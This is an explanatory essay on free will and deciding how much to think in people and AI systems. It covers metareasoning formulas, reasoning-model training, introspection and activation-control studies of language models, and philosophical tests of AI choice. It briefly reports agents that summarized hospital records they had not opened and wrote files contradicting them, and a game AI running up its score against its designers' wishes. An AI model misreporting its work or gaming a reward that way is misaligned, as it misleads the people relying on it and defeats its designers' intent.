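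Random noise may not be the whole explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a dull waiting period with people who skipped it on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial before self-chosen skips, which suggests a consistent process leading up to the action. The model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased beforehand, and that decrease would need a cause. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, reported that the early readiness potential doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. This removes one reason to treat the start of the potential as the start of an intention, but it doesn't settle what the signal is.

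### Choices that matter

Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms, they were picking, not choosing. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared picking with choosing in 18 people. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, their choice decided which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

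People took about 2.3 seconds to choose when the choice mattered and 1 second when it didn't. Choices that mattered closely matched the ratings people had given the charities earlier, scoring 0.91 for consistency, where 0.5 is chance, while choices that didn't matter scored 0.52. There was a clear readiness potential before key presses for choices that didn't matter, but before those that did, it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

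Failing to find a signal in 18 people doesn't prove that it was absent. By one statistical measure the evidence was inconclusive, and by others it favored there being no signal. Maoz and colleagues found the typical downward slope in 14 of the 18 people before arbitrary choices, but also in 5 before choices that mattered. Still, the difference between the two conditions was large, and it remained when the researchers compared the quicker deliberate choosers with the slower arbitrary ones. That difference is a good reason not to use experiments on when to flex a wrist to draw conclusions about decisions such as whether to read a medical letter or whether to steal.

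This isn't a reason to think that deliberate choices have no earlier causes, because the ratings people gave before the experiment predicted most of their donations, and nearly all of them in the easy cases. Maoz and colleagues themselves suppose that the value of each option drives deliberate decisions, while noise drives arbitrary ones.

The grip experiment and the patients who have plans but can't begin them support the moderate version of the faculty claim, that starting to act is a function people can lose while keeping much of their judgment. Nobody has tested the more ambitious version, that a person with exactly the same history could choose either way. To test it, scientists would have to return someone's brain to the exact state it was in before a choice and let them choose again, as God does with Alice in van Inwagen's story. Even if the person then chose differently, random noise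 of the kind in Schurger's model could explain the change just as well as a will that originates its own acts.

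## Deciding how much to think: calculation in people and in AI systems

Rand held that people must choose to focus before they can reason, so the choice can't be a conclusion of their reasoning. Some computer scientists and psychologists instead treat this choice as one more evaluation. Thinking takes time and effort and may not lead to anything better, so a mind can weigh these against the likely benefit and think only when the benefit is greater. They call this metareasoning, or reasoning about whether to reason, about what and for how long. If they are right, people need no will beyond reason to choose to focus.

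### What another minute of thought is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they value a piece of thinking by how much it is likely to improve the eventual decision, minus what it costs. A simple version of their "value of computation", or VOC, is:

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − max *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

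Here *b* is what the person believes now, *c* is a possible piece of thinking, such as a minute spent on the letter, and *a* is an action they could take. *U*(*a* | *b*) is how good that action looks given their beliefs, and "max" picks the action that looks best. Thinking would leave the person with new beliefs, *b*′, which they can't know in advance, so E averages over the beliefs they might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. The cost is usually time or energy. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the resulting rule. A rational agent does whatever thinking has the highest VOC, and when no thinking has a VOC above zero, it stops and acts.

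Suppose the letter-holder's best plan so far, leaving the letter until Monday, is worth 60. If they think for another minute, there is a 30% chance that they will find an option worth 90, such as opening the letter now with their cousin the nurse on the phone. Otherwise they will wait until Monday. The minute of thinking subtracts 5 from the value of the result.

- Expected value after thinking: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69
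- Gain over acting now: 69 − 60 = 9
- Net value of thinking: 9 − 5 = +4

So they should think. But if dread raises the burden of thinking to 12, the net value is 9 − 12 = −3, and they avoid thinking about it. Thinking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of finding the better option were above 40%.

This formula assumes that the person acts when the minute ends. In Russell and Wefald's full definition, the person may keep thinking, which can change the answer. Suppose the first minute subtracts 5 from the total and produces nothing but dread, while a second minute would subtract 2 and have an even chance of producing the option worth 90. Together the two minutes are worth 15 − 7 = +8, but the first alone is worth −5, so a person who looks only one minute ahead never starts. Researchers often use short-sighted calculations like this one because, as *Improving Human Decision-Making by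 Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes, the full calculation is generally too hard to compute.

The value of computation counts thinking as useful only if it might lead to a better choice. By that measure, someone who has already concluded that reading the letter is best has little to gain from more thought. But James thought that they must still keep the letter in mind or they won't open it, and the value of computation also leaves out this use of thinking.

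### Effort as an investment

A theory that Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published in 2013 covers this case. It is about cognitive control, the effort of keeping to a task when habits or distractions pull a person elsewhere. They define the expected value of control, or EVC, as:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ [Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

The state is the person's situation, and the signal is the control they might exert. According to *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models*, the signal has an identity, which is the task it supports, and an intensity, which is how hard the person tries. Pr is the probability of each outcome given that signal and state. Value covers what the outcome brings now and what it makes possible later, and Σ adds up the results for all the outcomes. Cost rises with the signal's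 intensity.

Suppose getting to the end of the letter is worth 30 and wandering off is worth nothing. A slight effort subtracts 2 and gives the letter-holder a 30% chance of finishing, so its value is 9 − 2 = 7. A serious effort subtracts 12 and gives them a 60% chance, so its value is 18 − 12 = 6. They should therefore make the slight effort, though they will fail on most evenings. If a friend sat with them and halved the amount subtracted for the serious effort, its value would rise to 12, and they should make that effort instead. On this theory, people make the effort with the highest expected value, whereas James believed that people might choose their effort freely.

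*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* presents the theory as a way to explain control over habits without the kind of little controller inside the head that Locke objected to. Habits run by default, and control takes over when a habit would not bring the outcome a person wants. The theory gives a central role to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, roughly the area where Parvizi's electrical stimulation produced a "will to persevere".

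### Whether the calculation explains evasion

These calculations describe what happens when the letter-holder turns to the electricity bill, but they can explain it only if the numbers are known before anyone sees what the person does. If a theorist infers that thinking cost 12 only from the fact that the person looked away, the theorist could have found a cost to fit any behaviour. Bissell's appeal to the strongest preference had the same fault.

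Experimenters can avoid this by setting some of the numbers themselves. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies of how hard people work when they expect different rewards and different odds that effort will earn them. People performed best when they expected both to be high. In the second study, both factors also increased two electrical brain signals, one linked to evaluating the cue and the other to preparing to exert control. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that people respond faster when good performance earns a reward, but more slowly and accurately when mistakes bring a penalty.

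These are laboratory tasks with small stakes, but the same method could work for letters. If the theory is right, people will look away less when a friend keeps them company, which makes looking easier, or when they learn that early treatment helps more than they thought, which makes looking more useful. If such changes made no difference to how often people looked away, that would count against the theory.

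The theory is less able to explain what is wrong with evasion. If thinking about the letter is worth −3, the person is right to stop, but Rand meant something worse than a sensible decision to stop thinking. A defender can say that evaders get the numbers wrong. They may expect the unpleasantness of a minute's thought to be 12 when it would actually be 5, or they may look only one minute ahead. This fits people who finally open a letter and wonder why they waited so long. But it makes evasion a miscalculation, and medieval critics of intellectualism had already objected that nobody miscalculates on purpose.

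### Calculating whether to calculate

Working out the value of a minute's thought also takes thought. A person would seem to need another calculation to decide whether the first was worth doing, and so on without end, much as in Ryle's regress of volitions. The calculation can also take more effort than it saves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that a good reasoner who planned every step of thought perfectly would often do worse than one who planned none, because both would reach the same answer and the second would do so with less effort. A moderate amount of planning can be better than either extreme. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) treats this as a problem of dividing effort between planning a solution and carrying it out.

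An account of how people decide how long to deliberate can also be circular. Some researchers proposed that people adjust this time according to how far apart the options are in value. *Phantom controllers* objects that people deliberate to find out those values, so anyone who already knew them would not need to deliberate. It suggests that people rely on information that is easier to get, such as how uncertain they feel or how rewarding their surroundings have been lately. A later paper on the same dispute, *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, cites many studies in which people used such information to adjust how certain they had to be before choosing.

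Learned habits can also use easily available information, and they stop the regress. Suppose that for years, thinking about bills has saved the letter-holder money, while thinking about hospital letters has upset them and given them no new ideas. Each experience makes them slightly more or less likely to think the next time. Eventually the sight of a hospital logo is enough to turn their attention away. The habit roughly reflects how worthwhile thinking was in the past, but they calculate nothing, so they don't need an earlier calculation to decide whether to calculate. This also explains how people can avoid a thought without having it first, since they react to the logo and not to what the letter might say. The habit may serve them badly when a letter is unlike the earlier ones.

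A habit requires neither deliberation nor focus, so the results of past thinking could determine whether someone focuses even when they are half asleep. Binswanger would reply that habits only incline people, and neither experiments on costs and rewards nor brain studies can refute him. But if habits can determine whether someone focuses, the choice to focus doesn't have to come before all evaluation.

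### Why a transformer's "attention" is not a choice

Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each one. In a step called "attention", it updates one token's numbers using information from other tokens.

In the sentence "She hid the letter under the magazine because it frightened her", the numbers that represent "it" should include information from "letter". The model computes a "query" from "it" and a "key" from each word so far, then scores how well the query matches each key. Suppose "letter" scores 2, "magazine" scores 1, "hid" scores 0 and the other words score low enough to ignore. The model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of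 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It then adds information from the three words to the numbers for "it" in those proportions.

Training sets the numbers that produce the queries and keys, and the attention weights then follow automatically from the text. That alone doesn't rule out choice, since determinists think people's choices also follow from earlier conditions. But the step involves no goal that the model could lose sight of and return to, so it isn't a choice about what to attend to. A large model computes thousands of these weightings for each token, whether it is dwelling on a subject or avoiding it. They resemble the visual processing that lets a person see a letter more than the person's decision to keep looking at it. Directed attention, if models have it, is more likely to show in what the whole system does over many steps, such as how long it works on a problem.

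### How reasoning models learn when to stop

Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Developers typically train them to do this by reinforcement learning:

1. The model makes many attempts at a problem with an answer that a program can check.
2. The program marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. Training makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely, including the point at which it stopped thinking and answered.

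In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which it had trained by rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The reward did not depend on length, but the model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

A reward like this doesn't discourage waste, so some researchers add a penalty for length. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* bases its reward on Russell and Wefald's idea, giving credit for reasoning that helps and penalizing the rest. The resulting models used 20% to 37% fewer tokens and performed about as well. In 2025 Jiajie Zhang and colleagues trained models to decide whether to think at all, with a reward that favored answering immediately as long as accuracy didn't fall. On three sets of mathematics problems, one small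 model's responses became 53% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose slightly.

These models don't calculate the value of each further thought. The researchers decide how much accuracy is worth how many tokens, and training turns that decision into a habit, so the regress stops as it does for people. But the letter-holder spends their own time and feels dread while thinking, whereas a developer or customer, not the model, pays for the model's tokens.

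Depending on the model, users and developers may also be able to switch thinking off, choose a level of effort or limit the number of tokens. For example, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran OpenAI's o3 model at "medium" effort. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, allowed models up to 2,048 tokens of thinking in one experiment, and one small model often reached the limit before it had finished. Within such limits, a model thinks until it produces a token that marks the end of its thinking, and training has shaped when that happens.

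Models often think for the wrong length of time. Xingyu Chen and colleagues (2025) found that one model worked through 13 solutions when asked to add 2 and 3. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) found that longer thinking made some answers worse. When they added irrelevant details to simple counting questions, the details misled the Claude models more the longer the models thought.

Yue Wang and colleagues (2025) described a fault they called underthinking, in which models keep switching from one approach to another. More than 70% of the wrong answers they studied contained at least one correct line of thought that the model had abandoned. The wrong answers tended to be longer than the right ones. A model can therefore think too long overall but too briefly about each idea, like a person lying awake worrying.

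AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, must decide more than when to stop reasoning. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's comparison of benefits and drawbacks to agents that operate programs on a screen. Such an agent can reason, use a tool, look at the screen again or check whether its last action worked. Each step takes time and may not improve the agent's next action.

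### Thinking about aquariums

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first posted in October 2025, tested whether a model can keep a subject in mind while it writes about something else. Lindsey asked nine Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in other trials told them not to think about the word. Lindsey had already recorded the pattern of internal activity, or activations, that each model produced for the word, and measured how closely its activations matched this pattern while it copied the sentence.

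In every model, the match was closer after "think about" than after "don't think about". Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to. When Lindsey used prompts that mentioned the word without giving an instruction, such as "I don't often think about" it, the difference between positive and negative wordings was much smaller or absent, so the models weren't just reacting to a negative word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded before the last stage of processing, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote. In older models it lasted to the end, as if the model were preparing to write the word.

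Most models still showed more of the pattern than usual when the instruction was *not* to think about the word. People have a similar problem when they try not to think about a white bear. Other studies agree only in part on how far the comparison holds:

- *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a suppressed idea was harder to detect in the activations than one the prompt simply mentioned, but much easier to detect than one it left out.
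- *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that models became *more* likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it.
- Kowalski and colleagues (2026), whose work Baldelli and colleagues summarize, found that telling models not to think about an idea made it as hard to detect as if nobody had mentioned it.

The studies differ in their models, instructions and measures, so they don't settle how well models can suppress an idea. The evidence is more consistent that instructions can make a model think of an idea. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extended this result to a model that processes images. While the model wrote a fixed sentence about a photo, telling it to "imagine" an object produced a stronger trace of that object than telling it "do not think about" the object. This held for 95% to 99% of objects at the relevant stages of processing.

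In July 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up on newer Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It uses a tool that lists the words a model's activations make it likely to say, now or later. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was halfway through the word "crookedly", the top word on the list was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared at an intermediate stage of processing and "seven" at a later one, though the model wrote neither. Models could therefore do some work on one subject while writing about another, and larger models generally succeeded more often.

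Gurnee and colleagues also found that telling a model to "ignore" an idea left some trace of it, and that "don't think about" left more. After one failure to suppress the idea, the word "damn" appeared on the list. This is weak evidence of frustration, because the tool shows what a model is disposed to say, and people often write "damn" when they fail at something. Outside commentaries on the paper, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), include a replication of some of its findings on a model that anyone can download.

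These results show that models can keep an idea active on request, which is part of what James meant by willing. But in every case a researcher supplied both the idea and the instruction. Lindsey also suspects that models do this with much the same mechanisms they would use to talk about the word.

### Controlling activations by feedback

Another group of experiments is modeled on neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the researchers showed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to several hundred sentences about good and bad behavior. They labeled each sentence 0 or 1 based on the model's activations as it processed the sentence. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that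 would produce a given label, or shift its activations toward a given label while processing a sentence the researchers supplied.

The models could do all three to some extent and improved with more examples. They did best when the label tracked something with a clear meaning, such as whether the behavior was moral. Their control was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence, which suggests they had been controlling their activations mainly by choosing what to write. A person can calm down in a similar way by reading something soothing.

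Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that even the weaker effect may not be evidence of inner control. A model can infer from the examples that label 1 goes with kind behavior and prepare to write something kind. Its activations may reflect this plan even if the researchers then replace its sentence. In their own test, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it saw a score based on its activations. It had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured.

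They tested four models on three kinds of content. The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effects were small and most of the successes involved one dataset or one model. Average activations also drifted upward when the scores were random, so an experimenter who checked only whether scores rose would have mistaken this drift for control. Baldelli and colleagues later ran a similar test on ten models and found consistent control in three, with effects of at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

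The models therefore did much better when the instruction named what to think about than when they had to discover it from a score. Holding an idea in mind when someone names it is a more limited ability than managing one's own thinking. Aoki and colleagues report that another 2026 paper, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, similarly found that reasoning models have less control over what appears in their chains of thought than over their final answers.

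### Agents with nothing to do

In all these experiments, someone tells the model what to do. Szeider studied what agents do without a task. He gave six models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, a memory, a way to message a human operator and a prompt that said, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model had three runs of ten cycles. After each cycle, the program restarted the agent with the note it had just written to itself.

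In seven of the 18 runs, agents set themselves projects. One o3 agent studied how ants find food, invented an algorithm based on "negative pheromones", wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code. In four runs, agents experimented on themselves. For example, a Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead. In the other seven runs, agents philosophized about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Opus always chose philosophy, which suggests that training largely determined what the agents did when they were free to choose.

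The agents had more help than "no task" implies. Their prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction that they "must proactively choose what to explore". The program also restarted them after every cycle, so they never had to resume on their own.

Agents did much less in a larger study. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten models folders of realistic public-service records, such as staffing tables for a hospital ward, with problems an agent could find and fix. The folders changed only if the agent changed them. Some agents received an open prompt, such as "Do what you want", and others had to write a short summary of the files. Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

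| | Open prompts | Explicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

With open prompts, agents in 80.3% of runs reached the turn or time limit without writing a file. They resembled the patients who acted only when someone prompted them, except that the agents stayed active. Across all conditions, the agents spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files. When given a task, they instead read too little before writing, and half the time they summarized records they hadn't opened.

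Some of the idle agents may have been waiting for permission. In 32.4% of the runs with open prompts, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, which is reasonable before changing a hospital's records. But in about half the runs the agent wrote no file and gave no such reason. Asking agents to look at the files and "see what needs doing" made almost no difference to most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, working on one of the problems in 87% of its runs with this prompt, though in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the ten models were small or old, so Kozachek and Srivastava's figures may not apply to stronger agents.

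Training agents to complete tasks may make them less likely to explore. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had 100 steps to explore simulated environments without being told what to achieve. A small model, Qwen3-4B, found 28.5% of the things the researchers had listed as worth finding. After training that rewarded it for completing tasks, it found 18.8%.

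## Whether an AI system can choose: the tests proposed

Whether an agent chose to explore a folder or finish a task depends on what choosing is, so researchers can't settle the question by counting how often it does these things. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several tests for choice, and they disagree even about two fairly ordinary machines.

One is a traditional chess program. It lists the legal moves, follows each through the opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. The other is a language-model agent that a patient has asked to book a hospital scan as early as possible. The hospital offers Tuesday, Wednesday and a Monday three weeks away. The agent compares the dates with the patient's calendar, books Tuesday and checks that a confirmation has arrived. If none has, it changes its plan and tries again. *From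 the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a review of such agents, describes this loop of planning, acting, reflecting and revising as the difference between them and models that only answer prompts.

### McCarthy: comparing consequences

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought a system has a basic kind of free will if it works out what its possible actions would lead to and then does the one whose result it prefers. For two actions, McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, gives a rule that amounts to this:

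Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the actor prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂

Here *s* is the present situation, and Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation the actor expects after doing *a*. In McCarthy's example, greedy John prefers whichever situation leaves him richer, so he chooses an action that would leave him with $2 million over one that would leave him with $1 million. Nothing in the rule is random, but to apply it John must represent two futures, one of which will never happen. For McCarthy, free will is a deterministic process that uses a picture of the world in which several things could happen. He leaves praise and blame aside, so his account is close to the deflationary view of the will as reasoning that ends in action.

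The chess program passes this test, but a tic-tac-toe program that looks up every position in a table fails, even if it plays the same moves as a program that compares its options. Ken Thompson built programs that play chess endgames with five or fewer pieces by table lookup. By this test, a chess program that switched to such a table late in the game would stop exercising free will. McCarthy accepts that a system's structure matters as well as its behavior. He also thinks that a frog only reacts when it catches a fly, and so has less free will than the chess program.

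Because structure matters, the test is harder to apply to the booking agent. The agent may write that Tuesday is the earliest date and that the calendar is free. If this comparison determines the booking, the agent passes. But perhaps the comparison had no influence, and the agent would have booked Tuesday anyway because people usually take the first date on a form.

An experiment that McCarthy proposed for apes suggests a way to test whether an AI agent predicts the results of its choices. An ape moves a lever left or right, which sends a prize bouncing down through six baffles, either to the ape or to a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practiced on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without more trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the prize would go. Researchers could likewise give the agent unfamiliar combinations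 of dates, prices and appointments. Language models are trained on so much text, though, that it is hard to be sure a combination is new to them.

In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) separates having choices from knowing that one has them. A chess program considers its moves one at a time and keeps their scores, but it doesn't consider the moves as a whole. Human players do this when they notice that a position is "cramped", with few moves that aren't disastrous. A robot that could consider its options as a whole might conclude that it had too few today and arrange to have more next time. The booking agent could do something similar by asking the hospital for more dates.

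The same paper gives a sense in which a deterministic program *can* do what it won't do. Suppose we disconnected the program from its outputs and sent moves in its place. If some sequence of moves would lead to checkmate, the program can checkmate, even if its code ensures that it will play something else. This captures part of what people mean by "can", but McCarthy admits that it gives odd results for human beings. If we make the disconnection at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would get them over it.

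He therefore suggests disconnecting the person further in, at an imaginary "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. He knows that philosophers and psychologists have called it senseless to separate the will from the intellect, because nobody can define such an organ precisely. He thinks the organ may still be a useful approximation, though it probably doesn't match any particular part of the brain. A separate will is used here only to mark the difference between what a person was able to do and what they decided to do. This would not have satisfied Scotus, who wanted the decision itself to be open.

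### List: the best explanation of what a system does

The philosopher Christian List starts from the way people explain one another's behavior. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* It acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It has more than one course of action to choose from.
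- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Judges rely on something like these conditions when they hold a person responsible for a planned crime but not for harm done while sleepwalking.

To find out whether a machine meets these conditions, List adapts Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. For Dennett, anything we can predict well in this way is an intentional system. List makes a weaker claim, that the success of such explanations is evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. This evidence is distinct from agency itself, as a driving license is distinct from the ability to drive.

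We would naturally say that the booking agent chose Tuesday because it was trying to get an early scan and found that Tuesday was free. Describing the billions of multiplications involved would explain much less. Critics answer that a language model has no stable beliefs, since it may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it. List accepts that this is largely an empirical matter. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that accurate internal representations of the world would help a model predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. He also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models represented places and dates fairly consistently across different prompts.

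List moves quickly from agency to alternative possibilities. He says that to explain why the agent booked Tuesday *rather than* Wednesday, we have to assume that it could choose either. But we may need to assume only that the agent *represented* both dates, as greedy John represented two futures, which doesn't settle whether it could really have chosen either.

### Two tests for a difference-making cause

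For causal control, List uses an account of causes that he developed with Peter Menzies. A person's mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two statements are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, they would also have performed it.

Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises an arm. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, and it would still have gone up with the same intention in a slightly warmer room. The exact state of every neuron in the person's brain fails the first of these tests, because if one neuron had fired a moment later, that state would not have existed, but the person would still have intended to vote yes and raised the arm. So the intention made the difference, even though it consists of activity in neurons.

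Researchers could run both tests on the booking agent. First they would change its goal from the earliest date to the latest and see whether it books the Monday. Then they would restore the goal and change things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the dates or the wording of the hospital's page. An agent that always takes the first date on the form would fail. A stricter experiment would change the model's internal representation of the goal without changing the patient's instruction. List's account has the advantage that researchers could carry out these experiments now.

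The chess program seems to pass both tests, since it would play differently if someone changed its scoring rule to reward losing. Yet List thinks we shouldn't say it has free will. We can describe it as a rule that turns each position into exactly one next position, without mentioning choices, and he thinks this explains its moves equally well. He says the same of a thermostat, which we could describe as "believing" that a room is too cold but don't need to.

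The comparison with a thermostat is unfair to the chess program. A sentence or two can fully describe a thermostat, but nobody can write out the right move for every chess position. The short way to state the program's rule is that it picks the move with the best score. List concedes in a footnote that someone who has to mention the scoring to state the rule may not have eliminated choice. He also says that free will may come in degrees, so he could attribute a little of it to the chess program, as McCarthy does.

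List would attribute choice to a machine if it were too complex to explain in practice without mentioning goals and beliefs. But that depends partly on who is explaining it. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can work out a chess program's next move from its electronics. If human researchers learned to do this with the booking agent, the agent wouldn't lose any abilities. List can agree, because he treats explanation only as evidence of an ability, but then he needs to say more about what that ability is. McCarthy at least gives a definite answer, that the ability consists in comparing consequences.

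### Open options and deterministic algorithms

Many programs are deterministic, and the random numbers that others use usually come from a deterministic calculation. List notes that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, meaning they think free will is compatible with determinism. But he can't just rely on their view, because some compatibilists think free will doesn't require alternative possibilities, and he thinks it does.

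List answers that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Suppose we describe the agent as wanting a scan this week and knowing that Tuesday and Wednesday are free. Many different states of the computer's memory fit this description. From some of them the agent will book Tuesday, and from others Wednesday. The description in terms of goals and beliefs therefore allows both outcomes, even though the exact state of the memory allows only one. List argues that the possibilities left open by the agent's goals and beliefs are the relevant ones, because choices exist only at the level at which we describe agents.

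A critic will say that both dates look open only because the description leaves out the facts that determine the choice. List would answer that our best explanations of agents leave those facts out too. This shows that "the agent could have booked Wednesday" can be true and useful to say about a deterministic machine. It doesn't show that both options were open given *everything* that came before, which is what Scotus and Reid wanted.

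Ville Kokko, a philosopher at the University of Turku, raises a different problem in a paper for the 2025 convention of AISB, a British society for AI research. If free choices must be undetermined even at the level of reasons, someone who sees that Tuesday is clearly best might still book Monday for no reason. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz had tried to solve this by distinguishing the options people can take from those they can take with their own endorsement. On their view, Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other", could have taken back his criticisms of the Church, but not with endorsement. Kokko points out that Luther might then still have taken them back, despite his convictions.

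Kokko therefore divides choice into a set of open options and a "choice function" that selects one of them based on the agent's reasons. The function is deterministic, so if one option is best, the agent takes it. The options must be open so that the agent can take whichever one its reasons favor, and the function must be reliable so that the agent does take it. This is a sensible repair, but it makes the theory much less libertarian. The chess program also has a set of open options (its legal moves) and a function that selects one of them.

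Kokko thinks the program falls short because it has a single goal. In his view, agents are freer the better they respond to *all* their reasons. An addiction makes a person less free because one desire overrides everything else they care about. Similarly, a game-playing AI may run up its score by moving back and forth on one spot when its designers wanted it to finish the game. Kokko calls such a system a partial agent, and contrasts it with a person who is trying to reach a flag in a field but stops to help someone injured there.

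The booking agent does better if it notices that a Tuesday scan would make the patient miss a funeral, and asks before booking. Kokko suggests that any AI able to pursue goals intelligently in all sorts of circumstances would have to weigh goals in this way. That may be true, but an agent might take the funeral into account just to avoid a complaint. It would then weigh many considerations but still have only one goal.

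### Martela: agents that already pass

In 2025 the Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela argued that some AI agents already meet List's conditions. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he discusses Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Voyager experiments in the game and builds a library of skills that work. Martela argues the only viable way to explain either system is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says the same applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

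Voyager is useful evidence because anyone can watch what it does, change its circumstances and see whether it adapts. Spitenik is an imaginary drone with whatever abilities its author gives it, so it isn't evidence about current systems.

Martela claims only that these agents have "functional" free will. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or that they have "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will because it makes the functional kind sound like an inferior version of something else. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical version. He is also more cautious than Martela about current systems, since he aims to set out the criteria without showing that any particular AI meets them.

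*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that these criteria identify only "functional autonomy". It argues that robust free will requires an ability to revise one's ultimate ends in light of what one values, and that this ability requires consciousness and attitudes of the kind P. F. Strawson described, such as resentment. The paper denies that any current AI has robust free will, and warns that companies could escape blame by pointing to the free will of their systems. List can partly answer this worry, because he thinks responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will. But being able to revise one's ultimate ends is a very demanding condition for choice in general, since a person can decide to open a medical letter without revising any of theirs.

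### What temperature changes

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a weight, and the program running it usually samples one, meaning it draws a token at random, with heavier tokens more likely. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the weights matter. Suppose the booking agent has written "I will book the scan for" and only three words can come next, with weights 16, 4 and 1. At temperature 1, the program divides each weight by the total, 21, to get its probability. At temperature 2, it first takes the square root of each weight, giving 4, 2 and 1. At temperature 0.5, it first squares each weight, giving 256, 16 and 1.

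| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 94% | 76% | 57% |
| Wednesday | 6% | 19% | 29% |
| Monday | under 1% | 5% | 14% |

"Tuesday" is the most likely word at every temperature, and at zero the program always picks it. Raising the temperature makes "Monday" more likely but gives the agent no new reason to prefer that day.

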